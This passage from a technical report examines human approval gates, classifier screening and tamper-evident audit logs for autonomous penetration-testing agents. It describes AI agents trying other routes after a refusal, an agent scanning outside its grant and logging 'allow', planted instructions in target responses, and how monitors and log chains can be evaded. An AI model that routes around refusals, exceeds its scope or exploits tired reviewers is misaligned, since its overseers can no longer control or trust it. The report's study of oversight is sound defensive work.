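An attacker might fake the evidence that triggers containment and so get the owner's agent to shut down the service. A cap on how much the agent can switch off in an hour limits that damage. If a temporary firewall rule expires before the patch is ready, the weakness is open again. The harness should therefore call the person on duty before the rule expires and keep the rule in place until that person decides.

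### When a manufacturer must validate the fix

In a hospital, even containing an intrusion can affect patient care. An infusion pump disconnected from the network may keep delivering the drug, but it can lose updates to its dose limits or contact with the nurses' station. Clinical engineering and the ward lead should therefore agree in advance which connections the agent may block for each model of pump. A rule that lets the pumps communicate only with their management server may stop an intruder without taking the pumps offline.

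The manufacturer normally has to provide the permanent repair. Before releasing an update, it has to verify that the change works as designed and, where necessary, validate that the device still does its clinical job. For a pump, this could include measuring the flow rate, triggering the alarms and running it on battery. In the US, the FDA generally doesn't need to review a change in advance if its only purpose is to strengthen security, so a manufacturer that blames a long delay on the FDA should be able to explain why its change needs review.

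The mruby example shows why this step matters. A pump that crashes when it receives a malformed message may at least sound an alarm. If a superficial patch prevents the crash but lets the pump accept a wrong number, the security test will pass and the pump may deliver the wrong dose.

The hospital's agent can draft a patch if it has the code, but the hospital should send the patch to the manufacturer with the finding instead of installing it. Once the manufacturer releases a validated update, clinical engineering tries it on a bench pump, then on a few out-of-use pumps, then on one ward at a time. Before installing the update, the engineer should ask whether the old version can be reinstalled, since some devices don't allow it.

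The server that manages the pumps may need the same care. It can look like an ordinary Windows machine, but a routine system update might break the manufacturer's software. The hospital should check which updates the manufacturer supports before it lets an agent install any.

If the manufacturer no longer supports the pump, there may never be a validated patch. The hospital then has to keep the network restrictions in place until it can replace the pumps.

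## How many approvals a reviewer can handle

The same few people often handle the approval gates for exploits, findings and fixes. In one afternoon, the manager of the energy company's portal may have to decide on an exploit, a severity rating and a patch. Every extra gate makes the other requests wait longer, and the manager may read each one less carefully.

### How long a request waits

Suppose one reviewer takes requests in the order they arrive and spends four minutes on each on average, which makes 15 an hour. Requests arrive at random, independently of each other, at a steady average rate. Decision times also vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones. Under these assumptions, the average time from request to decision, in hours, is

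1 ÷ (15 − requests per hour).

| Requests per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time from request to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27% | 5.5 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 1 hour |
| 15 or more | All of it | Grows without limit |

At 12 requests an hour, the reviewer is idle for 12 minutes of every hour, yet the average request waits 16 minutes before the reviewer opens it. This happens because requests often arrive close together, and the reviewer can't work ahead during quiet periods.

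The variation in decision times matters too. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a more general formula to people who review AI output:

average wait before review = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average decision time.

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's time in use, and c² measures how much decision times vary. c² is 0 if every decision takes exactly four minutes, and 1 under the assumptions above. At 12 requests an hour, the wait is 8 minutes when c² is 0 and 16 minutes when it is 1. If a few very hard requests raise c² to 4, the wait is 40 minutes, even though the average decision still takes four minutes. Sending the hard requests to a separate reviewer would keep them from delaying the easy ones.

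The model doesn't fit every test. A single agent that stops at each request can't send another until it has an answer, so no queue forms, but the agent sits idle while it waits. Many sub-agents do form a queue, and it may be longer than the formula predicts because sub-agents that start together tend to reach their first exploit at about the same time.

The NeuroSploit run in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* scheduled 245 agents in 3.55 hours. If each agent had made one approval request, reviewers would have received about 69 an hour. One reviewer answering 15 an hour would have needed more than 16 hours to answer them all. Four reviewers working at that rate would still have had 32 requests left when the run ended. Keeping up would have required at least five reviewers, and with five, the standard queueing formula gives an average time from request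 to answer of about 12 minutes.

If only the run's 27 findings had required approval, there would have been fewer than eight requests an hour. One reviewer could have answered each in about eight minutes, including the time the request spent waiting.

### Why a long queue leads to worse decisions

A reviewer who falls behind can work faster. To answer 20 requests an hour within 20 minutes on average, the reviewer would have to cut each decision from 4 minutes to 2.6.

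Bartolucci and Vivo assume that the chance of missing an error after r hours of review is

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr),

where p₀ is the chance with no review, p∞ is the chance that remains however long the reviewer looks, and κ is the reviewer's skill. As an illustration, set p₀ to 1 and p∞ to 0.2, and suppose the reviewer catches half of the errors in four minutes. In two minutes, the same reviewer would catch 31%.

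They then show that a reviewer who wants to minimise the total cost of errors and delays should check less as the queue grows, letting more low-risk and medium-risk work through unread and spending less time even on the risky items. This is a mathematical result without data from real reviewers. If it holds, reminding busy reviewers to be careful won't help much, because their haste is a sensible response to the queue.

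### What approval rates do and don't show

Most of the evidence on approving agents' actions comes from coding. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because if one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, someone has to show them a request they should refuse.

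Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command, using 1,053 professional testers it hired through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew they were under evaluation, but not for what. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, a second model that screens commands, blocked 89% of the same commands.

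Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so poor results from human reviewers helped its case. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where they had little to lose. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random, so people with long sessions may have differed from people with short ones. Yet even if real owners caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would still miss most of them.

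For the live exploit in the earlier cost example, a fall in attention of this size removes the whole benefit of the gate. With a 0.5 chance of catching a harmful request, the gate saved $500 per request. With a chance of 0.05, it saves

0.002 × 0.05 × $500,000 = $50,

which is what the review costs. The owner may even be worse off than without a gate, if colleagues take more risks because they believe someone is checking.

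Some users stop reviewing altogether. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic's data showing that new users let Claude Code run without prompts in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Anthropic describes this increase as growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A harness therefore shouldn't turn a series of approvals into a standing approval without asking the owner.

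*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. Some reports involved both.

### Better requests take longer to read

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much the content of a request matters in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups and gave each person 12 requests from an office agent, six of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe requests looked innocent on their own. For example, an agent might ask to send an approved auditor a file into which it had copied forbidden data several steps earlier.

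| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact command as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

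Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The results support the detailed request for the portal exploit, but they also show that detailed requests take longer to read. If each request takes twice as long to read, a reviewer can clear only half as many, so an owner who wants informed decisions has to ask for fewer of them.

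These volunteers were probably more alert than a real approver. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, and they had only 12 to judge.

### What hospitals have learned about alerts

Hospitals have studied a similar problem for decades. Their prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors in one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. Many overrides are correct, since the doctor may know that the combination is safe for the patient, so this figure, like the coding approval rates, doesn't show how many of the decisions were mistakes.

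Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for the cause of alert fatigue by analysing more than 1.2 million reminders to 112 primary care clinicians about vaccines, tests and similar care. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. If the first effect compounds, three more reminders per visit would cut acceptance to about a third of its original level.

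The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of six new reminders did not steadily decline over the following months. Fatigue in this study therefore came more from clutter and repetition than from heavy workloads or long exposure. The study compared clinicians but did not assign them different numbers of reminders, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

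Automation bias is a separate problem, in which people accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
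|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Training doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician summarises a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors scored significantly worse. The AI's explanations may not help much. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation, and reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to check.

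The mammogram result probably applies to security findings too. If the agent labels a weakness "critical", the approver sees that rating before forming an opinion. The harness could hide the agent's rating until the approver has entered their own. The lesson about clutter should also apply, since testing agents often send near-identical requests.

The comparison with live exploits is weaker. A doctor who overrules a drug alert has been warned of danger, but an approval request may contain no warning. The dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment stood out from routine coding work, whereas almost every gated request in a penetration test is an attack, so a harmful one looks much like the others. An approver who is responsible for the system might be more careful than a hired tester, but none of these experiments included people who approve penetration tests.

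### Do checkpoints cost more than they protect?

XBOW, which sells an autonomous testing system, argues in *Human-in-the-Loop AI Pentesting* that human checks at each step make a test dramatically slower and more expensive. It also argues that defenders who pause for review will struggle to keep up with attackers who use AI and don't pause. Francis deSousa, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, which also sells security products, takes a similar view. Quoted by Witts (2026) in *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try*, he called human review in many defence processes "too slow when you have an agentic attack".

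Kaplan, whose company Synack sells validation by human researchers, disagrees. He would let agents handle broad discovery and repeat tests alone, but wants people to validate every high or critical finding that reaches a customer. He argues that agents miss weaknesses that depend on how a business works, such as discount coupons that customers can combine in ways the shop never intended. Security leaders at the Black Hat conference also called for human oversight of high-risk agent actions, according to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026). Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, in the same article that promotes automatic screening. This advice carries extra weight because it goes against the company's commercial interest.

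XBOW's argument depends on how much the gates delay a repair. If an agent makes ten requests in a row and waits 20 minutes for each, the gates add 3 hours and 20 minutes. That would lengthen the exposure by about 0.3%, given the 52-day average for suppliers' fixes mentioned earlier. The owner also has to avoid crashing the server, which attackers don't, so it isn't sensible to try to match their speed at every step.

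XBOW's argument is stronger for an attack already in progress, when even 20 minutes may be too long, although containment measures that people approved in advance are the better answer in that case. The argument is also stronger when reviews make testing so expensive that the owner tests less often. At the earlier figure of $50 per review, 245 requests would cost $12,250 per run. If that made an owner switch from weekly to yearly tests, the average time between a new weakness appearing and the next test would rise from three and a half days to six months. Reviewing only 27 findings would cost $1,350. XBOW's argument is therefore good against a check at every step but poor against a few well-chosen gates.

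ARTEMIS's invalid findings and curl's batch of overstated reports both support Kaplan's case for validation. But validating a finding means reproducing it, which can take hours, and a tired approver who clicks "allow" hasn't reproduced anything. Kaplan's list of what agents can't do dates from January 2026, before the GPT-6 models took over Zero Energy, so part of it may be out of date.

The two companies disagree less than their marketing suggests. XBOW still has people set the scope, review results and handle difficult cases, and it concedes that step-by-step review keeps an agent within scope. They mainly disagree about whether other AI agents can confirm findings well enough to replace a person. Neither article gives figures that would settle this, such as the number of false findings or outages with and without human checks.

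### Reducing the load

The simplest remedy is to remove gates. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital where doctors received 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant on later review. The hospital redesigned the system to produce 75% fewer alerts, and doctors accepted it better. In the queue above, cutting requests from 12 an hour to 4 would reduce the average time to get an answer from 20 minutes to 5.5. However, the owner could remove the gate that would have caught the one serious mistake. The sorting procedure described earlier reduces that risk because it ranks actions by possible harm, regardless of how many requests they generate.

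The owner also has to decide what happens when the queue is full. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) proposes a system that tolerates more errors when reviewers are busy, so that fewer cases reach them. This would be a bad rule for live exploits, because an agent that sent many trivial requests would weaken the gate for the dangerous ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load for each reviewer, above which the system slows down, pauses low-priority agents or brings in more reviewers.

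Batching puts similar requests into one decision, which suits repeats like the near-identical database requests described earlier. But an approver can miss one harmful request among many safe ones. An approver who spends four minutes on a batch of 20 has an average of 12 seconds for each request. The harness should remove any request with a different target, command or possible harm from the batch, and show the combined effect of the rest. Batching also adds delay, since requests sent in hourly batches wait half an hour on average before anyone can see them.

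Standing approvals remove the wait, but people tend to write them too broadly. Anthropic found that nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had rules that in practice let the agent run any command. Claude Code's automatic mode now ignores such rules, and a testing harness could do the same. Expiry dates would also limit the damage from overly broad rules.

Standing rules can also make the remaining approval gates less effective. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Some participants approved or refused each action individually. Others first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

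The rules cut the prompts from 18 to 10.9 per person. But the rules group blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the people who decided every time. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the effort of writing them. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Perhaps they assumed that their rules had already removed the dangerous ones. Yan recruited part of the rules group later than the others, so the groups may also have differed. A testing team could guard against false reassurance by stating in each request that the earlier rules haven't established that the action is safe.

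With sampling, a reviewer checks a random share of requests and the rest run without review. An attentive reviewer who catches half of the harmful requests they see, but checks only a tenth of all requests, stops 5% of the harmful ones. A tired reviewer who catches 5% would have to check every request to stop as many. Sampling still lets the other 95% through, so it suits only actions that can do limited harm. It also tends to miss rare mistakes. If 1 request in 500 is harmful, a sample of 100 has an 82% chance of containing none.

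### Screening with a second model

A second model can review every request without fatigue. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that the company's coding agent had actually attempted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

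Anthropic shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It removes the agent's explanations and the responses from outside systems so that neither can lead the classifier to a bad decision. This design suits security testing, where the target's responses may contain planted instructions. Its drawback is that the classifier can't detect when a server starts to respond slowly.

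Its coding rules would also interfere with a penetration test. For example, they block searches for other people's credentials, which a testing agent may have permission to make. An owner would have to rewrite the rules and measure the error rates again.

The table compares arrangements for the live exploit, using the invented risk and loss from before and the 83% catch rate from coding.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests stopped | Loss avoided per request | Review cost per request |
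|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive reviewer checks all | 50% | $500 | $50 |
| Tired reviewer checks all | 5% | $50 | $50 |
| Attentive reviewer checks a tenth | 5% | $50 | $5 |
| Second model checks all | 83% | $830 | Very little |
| Second model, then an attentive reviewer | 91.5% | $915 | $50 |

In the last row, the reviewer adds $85 of benefit for $50. This assumes the reviewer still catches half of the requests the model missed, which is optimistic. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused 13.6% of all dangerous commands, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that the classifier had allowed. People and models seem to miss some of the same things. The reviewer has to catch at least 29% of the model's misses to be worth the $50.

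That doesn't justify letting the model approve live exploits alone. The 83% comes from ordinary coding work, and nobody knows how much lower it would be against a hostile target. For now, the second model should be able to refuse a request or flag an ungated one, while a person still has to approve anything behind a gate. The harness shouldn't show that person a "safe" verdict from the model, since the mammogram experiment suggests that many people would simply agree with it.

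When the model refuses a command, the agent may try another way to get the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents do this by design. The harness therefore needs an automatic stop after repeated refusals, as described earlier. Anthropic's system stops after three in a row.

### Measuring attention with planted requests

Changing reviewers during a long run is an obvious response to fatigue. Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 prompts, which a reviewer with 12 requests an hour would reach in just over four hours. A half-day shift therefore seems a reasonable starting point, although no experiment described here tested rotation. A new reviewer doesn't know what the agent has already done, so they may approve the last step of a harmful chain. The outgoing reviewer should explain the open requests and recent refusals to them. Rotation doesn't fix repetitive or unclear requests,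 which will soon tire the new reviewer too.

The owner has to measure reviewers' attention to know when a change is necessary. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests tracking queue age, approvals per hour, time spent on each request and how often reviewers overrule the agent. These figures are easy to collect but ambiguous, since a ten-second approval may mean that the reviewer was careless or that the request was simple. The framework therefore also recommends planting known-bad requests among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch.

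Ten planted requests are enough to identify a serious problem. If the owner requires a reviewer to catch at least three, one who catches only 5% of harmful requests would pass about 1% of the time, while one who catches half would fail about 5% of the time. The score would still be imprecise, because a reviewer who catches eight of the ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. At one planted request for every 20 real ones, the ten would be spread across 200 real requests and add 40 minutes to the reviewer's work.

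The right pass mark depends on the gate. For the live exploit, where the possible loss is $500,000, the review pays for itself if the reviewer catches more than 5% of harmful requests. If the possible loss were $100,000, the reviewer would have to catch more than 25%. A reviewer who falls below the pass mark should hand over to someone else. Before blaming the reviewer, the owner should check whether the requests have become too frequent or too vague.

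Planted requests can also mislead. If all of them ask to delete a database, reviewers will learn to spot deletions and may still approve a slow query that blocks payments. Good ones copy real near-misses, such as an address one digit outside the scope. The harness must block a planted request even if the reviewer approves it, and should notify the reviewer soon after the decision that the request was planted, so that nobody investigates a false emergency. Reviewers should know beforehand that some requests will be planted. The owner should leave them out during a live test on a ward, because a false alarm could draw a nurse away from a patient.

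## The records an auditor needs

Planted requests show whether a reviewer is paying attention during a test. An auditor usually arrives months later, when the reviewer may have changed jobs, and has to work from the records.

Suppose a customer of the energy company complains in February that someone read her invoices in November, the month of the penetration test. To find out whether the test was the cause, the auditor has to answer five questions.

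1. What did the agent propose, and on which system?
2. Who approved it, and what information did that person have?
3. What did the harness run?
4. What changed as a result?
5. What did the approver or the harness refuse?

### One complete record

This invented record covers the invoice search from the earlier example. The harness would write it as several log entries, so a crash after the approval wouldn't erase the approval.

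| Field | Entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Test and agent | Test 2026-131, record 412, agent web-03, with its model and harness versions | Harness |
| Proposed action | 17 November 2026, 14:02:11 UTC. While logged in as test customer A, request one invoice of test customer B from portal.example.com (203.0.113.20). Full command stored, fingerprint 7c1e | Harness |
| Purpose | Find out whether one customer can read another's invoices | Model, labelled as its text |
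| Reason for the gate | Target in scope; the command could expose personal data | Harness |
| What the approver saw | Copy of the request as displayed, with two attached responses. Opened 14:03:40 | Harness |
| Decision | Approved at 14:09:05 by M. Okafor, portal manager. One use, expires 14:24:05 | Harness |
| Approver's reason | "Both accounts are ours. The database administrator is on duty, and billing starts at 18:00." | Approver |
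| Final check | 14:09:06. Portal version 4.2, normal response times, no billing run | Harness |
| What ran | 14:09:07. Fingerprint 7c1e, matching the approved command | Harness |
| Result | One invoice of invented data in 0.4 seconds. Masked response stored | Harness |
| What changed | No data. A normal invoice search worked at 14:12 | Harness and database administrator |
| Related refusal | Record 405, 13:47. Okafor refused a request for 100 invoices because one was enough | Harness and approver |

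The auditor can see that this action returned only invented data and that the approver refused the request that might have reached the customer's invoices. The auditor could use the remaining records and the portal's own log to check whether anything else reached the invoices.

Suppose the log contains only "17 November, 14:09, exploit on customer portal: approved". That entry could describe a search for one test invoice or a download of every invoice in the database. The auditor can't tell who approved the exploit, whether it ran, or whether the agent changed it before running it. The log also omits the refusal at 13:47, so nobody would know to check whether the agent got the 100 invoices some other way.

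An owner can end up with such a log by relying on a workflow tool's built-in history. AWS recommends adding entries from the approval application, which has the reviewer's identity and reasons. It also recommends recording when the reviewer received the request and whether anyone escalated it.

The harness can capture almost everything in the sample record, but not what the approver checked outside the request, such as who was on duty, or why they accepted the risk. The model shouldn't draft that reason, because a busy approver would probably leave the draft unchanged. The time a request was opened also doesn't prove that anyone read it.

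The *AI Principles* of the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for card payments, suggests logging an AI system's prompts and reasoning where possible. The prompts can reveal instructions that a hostile target planted. The reasoning is weaker evidence, like the PocketOS agent's account of its own mistake.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A detailed record is of little use if someone can quietly change "refused" to "approved". A hash chain makes such an edit visible by including each record's fingerprint in the calculation of the next one:

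hᵢ = H(rᵢ ∥ hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is the text of record i, ∥ joins the two pieces, and H computes the fingerprint. The chain begins with a fixed value, h₀.

Suppose the manager refuses the request for 100 invoices, but a fault in the harness lets it run anyway. Someone at the testing firm later changes the refusal to an approval to hide this. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

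| Record | Original fingerprint | After an edit to record 2 | After a complete rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent requests 100 invoices | 4b1d | 4b1d | 4b1d |
| 2. Manager refuses (later "approves") | 92e7 | 92e7 stored, but the new text gives 1f38 | 1f38 |
| 3. Portal returns 100 invoices | c05a | c05a | e6b4 |

Recalculating the chain after the edit shows that record 2 no longer matches its fingerprint, 92e7. If the editor replaces 92e7 with the new fingerprint, 1f38, record 3 stops matching its own fingerprint, c05a, which depended on 92e7. But an editor who can change the whole file can also recalculate c05a and every later fingerprint. The rewritten chain then passes every check, and a computer can recalculate thousands of fingerprints very quickly.

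The owner can close this gap by storing a fingerprint where the editor can't reach it. If the harness sent c05a to the auditor on the afternoon of the test, the auditor could detect the change because the rewritten chain would end in e6b4. One fingerprint protects all the records before it without disclosing their contents. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* calls this external anchoring and lists several ways to do it: a signature made with a key kept outside the run, a trusted timestamp, write-once storage or a public log.

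Anchoring protects only the records written before the latest anchor. With hourly anchors, someone could still rewrite up to the last hour of the log. Anchoring also can't correct an entry that was false when it was written. For example, NeuroSploit scanned a target outside its grant and logged "allow", and a hash chain would have preserved that false entry.

### Which log checks dos Santos ran

Dos Santos's framework requires the harness to record every action in a hash chain and anchor the chain outside the system. He gave NeuroSploit a partial mark for this because it has the chain but not the anchor.

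| Check | Status |
|---|---|
| Detect a changed, removed or reordered record | Tests passed |
| Record refusals as well as actions | Test passed |
| Continue the same chain after reopening the log | Test passed |
| Detect substituted evidence, a swapped scope token or a shortened log | Planned, no result reported |
| Detect a complete rewrite | Needs anchoring, which is still a design |

Anchoring is probably needed to detect a shortened log as well as a complete rewrite, although dos Santos says only the rewrite needs it. If someone deletes record 3 in the example, records 1 and 2 still match their fingerprints. An anchor would reveal the deletion, and a rule that every log ends with a closing record might too.

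These were small software tests, and no commissioned test has yet shown that the log works. The 3.55-hour run on the practice website has no audit log. The files published with the paper include one, but it comes from a separate offline check, which the paper warns readers not to confuse with the run.

The planned record format also has no field for the approver or for what that person saw. It includes the agent, action, target, tool, result, scope token and the harness's policy decision, so a log could show that the harness allowed an exploit under the client's grant, but not that a person approved it. An owner who uses approval gates would have to add the missing fields.

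### When keeping everything is a mistake

A complete log of a penetration test may contain patients' names, working passwords and instructions for breaking into systems that are still vulnerable. It may also contain data that the system's owner is not allowed to keep. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, forbids most companies to store a card's security code after a payment is authorised, even in encrypted form. A harness that saves a raw server response could break that rule without anyone noticing.

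The owner can keep the sensitive material in a separate, restricted store and put only its fingerprint in the chain. When the law or the contract requires deletion, the owner deletes the material, and the auditor can still verify the chain. The auditor loses the evidence but can see that it existed, who deleted it and when. In a hospital, the retention periods described earlier determine how long the approvals and evidence must be kept.

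An attacker who finds the fingerprint of a six-digit patient number can recover the number by fingerprinting all million possibilities until one matches. The harness should therefore add a long random value to the material before computing the fingerprint, keep that value in the restricted store, and delete the value and the material together.

Detailed reasons also take time to write, which lengthens the queue. The reviewer in the earlier example received 12 requests an hour, spent four minutes on each decision, and answered in 20 minutes on average, including the time requests spent waiting. If writing a reason adds 30 seconds to each decision, the average rises to 45 minutes. If it adds a full minute, the reviewer can handle only 12 requests an hour, the same rate at which they arrive, and the queue grows without limit.

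For most approvals, the approver should only need to write one sentence about the deciding fact, since the harness fills in the rest of the record. Refusals and conditional approvals need a little more detail because the agent and the next reviewer have to act on them. Approvers would soon default to the first item on a menu of standard reasons, although a menu would be faster to use.

Standing approvals save the approver's time, but the harness should still record each use, with the rule that allowed it, who granted the rule and when it expires. Suppose a rule allows scans of office computers between 20:00 and 06:00, and the agent runs 4,000 of them. With individual records, an auditor could find a scan that ran at 06:04 or reached a medical server. If the owner later withdraws the rule, the auditor could also identify which results depended on it.

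### What the official rules ask for

PCI DSS requires penetration tests at least once a year and after significant changes. A qualified and organisationally independent person or outside firm must carry them out. The company must correct exploitable weaknesses, repeat the test to verify the corrections, and keep the results for at least 12 months.

None of this forbids using an agent, though the standard's non-binding guidance calls penetration testing "a highly manual process". The stated objective of one requirement also mentions "a competent manual attacker", and that objective is binding on a company that chooses its own way of meeting the requirement. Such a company may find it hard to justify a test with no human tester.

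The logging rules are more exact and require each entry to identify the user, the type of event, the time, the outcome, where the event originated and what it affected. The company must protect logs from changes, promptly copy them to a secure central server or other medium that is hard to modify, and keep them for 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available. Neither the logging rules nor the penetration-testing rules require a record of who approved each exploit.

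For fixes, however, *AI Principles* points out that the standard's rules on approving and auditing changes also apply to AI systems. It advises against letting AI give management-level approval, but accepts that a person may approve patches one by one or as a group, depending on the risk. The PCI Security Standards Council's separate guidelines, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025), state that an AI system can't act as the assessor. The assessor judges whether the company complies, so that rule doesn't settle who may do the penetration test.

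Vendors sometimes describe stricter rules than the official text contains. ZeroThreat, which sells a testing agent that fits its advice, writes that PCI DSS calls for testers who demonstrably do more than run automated tools, and that auditors want "the decision record" of what the agent proposed and who authorised it. The binding text requires a qualified, independent tester and a documented method. Keeping a decision record is good advice, but the claim that auditors want one is ZeroThreat's interpretation.

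SOC 2 leaves more decisions to the company. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of CPAs. The criteria mention penetration testing as one way for management to evaluate its controls, but don't prescribe a tester or a log format for agents. In the more thorough type of report, the accountant checks whether the controls worked over a period of months. If the company lists "a manager approves every live exploit" as a control, the accountant will probably ask for a sample of those approvals, so the company needs to keep a record of them.

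The EU's rules for banks are much more detailed about the testers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) covers threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate a realistic attack on the live systems of large banks and other important financial firms. An outside team normally needs a manager with at least five years' experience, at least two other testers with two years each, and five references from earlier tests. In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire testers who don't meet these requirements if it reduces the added risk and records how. An agent has no career history, so a bank could use one as a tool for a qualified team but could hardly present the agent as the team.

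The regulation also requires the bank to appoint someone to manage the test from day to day, and the supervising authority takes part in every phase. The bank must keep evidence of the testers' qualifications. Testers may not add systems to the scope without authorisation, and at the end they must securely delete the passwords they captured. The testers and the bank's defenders later replay the attack together. After an active phase of 12 weeks or more, they would struggle to do that without a record of each step.

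### Whether the EU AI Act reaches a testing agent

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically and to let people oversee and stop them. Organisations that use such systems must normally keep the logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action in advance.

These duties would not usually apply to a security-testing agent, because security testing isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. For critical infrastructure, the list covers safety components in its management and operation. One of the Act's recitals excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, though a recital guides interpretation and isn't binding. The energy company might think the duties apply if it relies on a short summary such as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, which describes the category more broadly as AI "used in critical infrastructure".

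The agent's risk classification could change if the company had it send fake phishing emails and used the results to evaluate individual employees, because the rules on AI at work might then apply. In a hospital, a clinical AI model that the agent audits may be high-risk, but that wouldn't make the agent high-risk.

The high-risk duties also do not yet apply. Amendments postponed them from 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the list, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in technical standards and national preparations as reasons.

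### Judging whether the gates work

With good records, the owner can check the gates as well as the agent. The easiest check is to compare approved actions with executed ones. Every action that required approval should match one valid, unused approval with the same fingerprint. The harness can check this for all actions, but a faulty harness may fail to log what it ran, so someone should compare its log with the firewall's or the target server's. An exploit that appears only in the server's log bypassed either the gate or the harness.

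Refusal rates are as ambiguous as the approval rates discussed earlier. Suppose two owners each receive 1,000 requests and refuse 1% of them.

| | First owner | Second owner |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10 | 100 |
| Harmful requests refused | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful requests approved | 0 | 90 |
| Refusal rate | 1% | 1% |

A low refusal rate can be misleading, because it may come from a careful agent with an excellent reviewer or from a bad agent with a reviewer who misses nine out of ten harmful requests. A high rate can be just as misleading, since it may come from dangerous requests, vague ones or an overcautious reviewer.

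An auditor can tell the two owners apart by having another reviewer check a sample of their past approvals. If the reviewer recognises every harmful request, a random sample of 30 approvals from the second owner has about a 94% chance of revealing at least one. If the reviewer recognises only half, the chance is still about 75%. A sample from the first owner would reveal none.

The second reviewer should see only what the approver saw, not the outcome. Otherwise, a reasonable approval may look careless because the portal later crashed. The sample should also include extra decisions made late at night, late in a long shift or about the most dangerous actions, because a random sample might contain very few of them.

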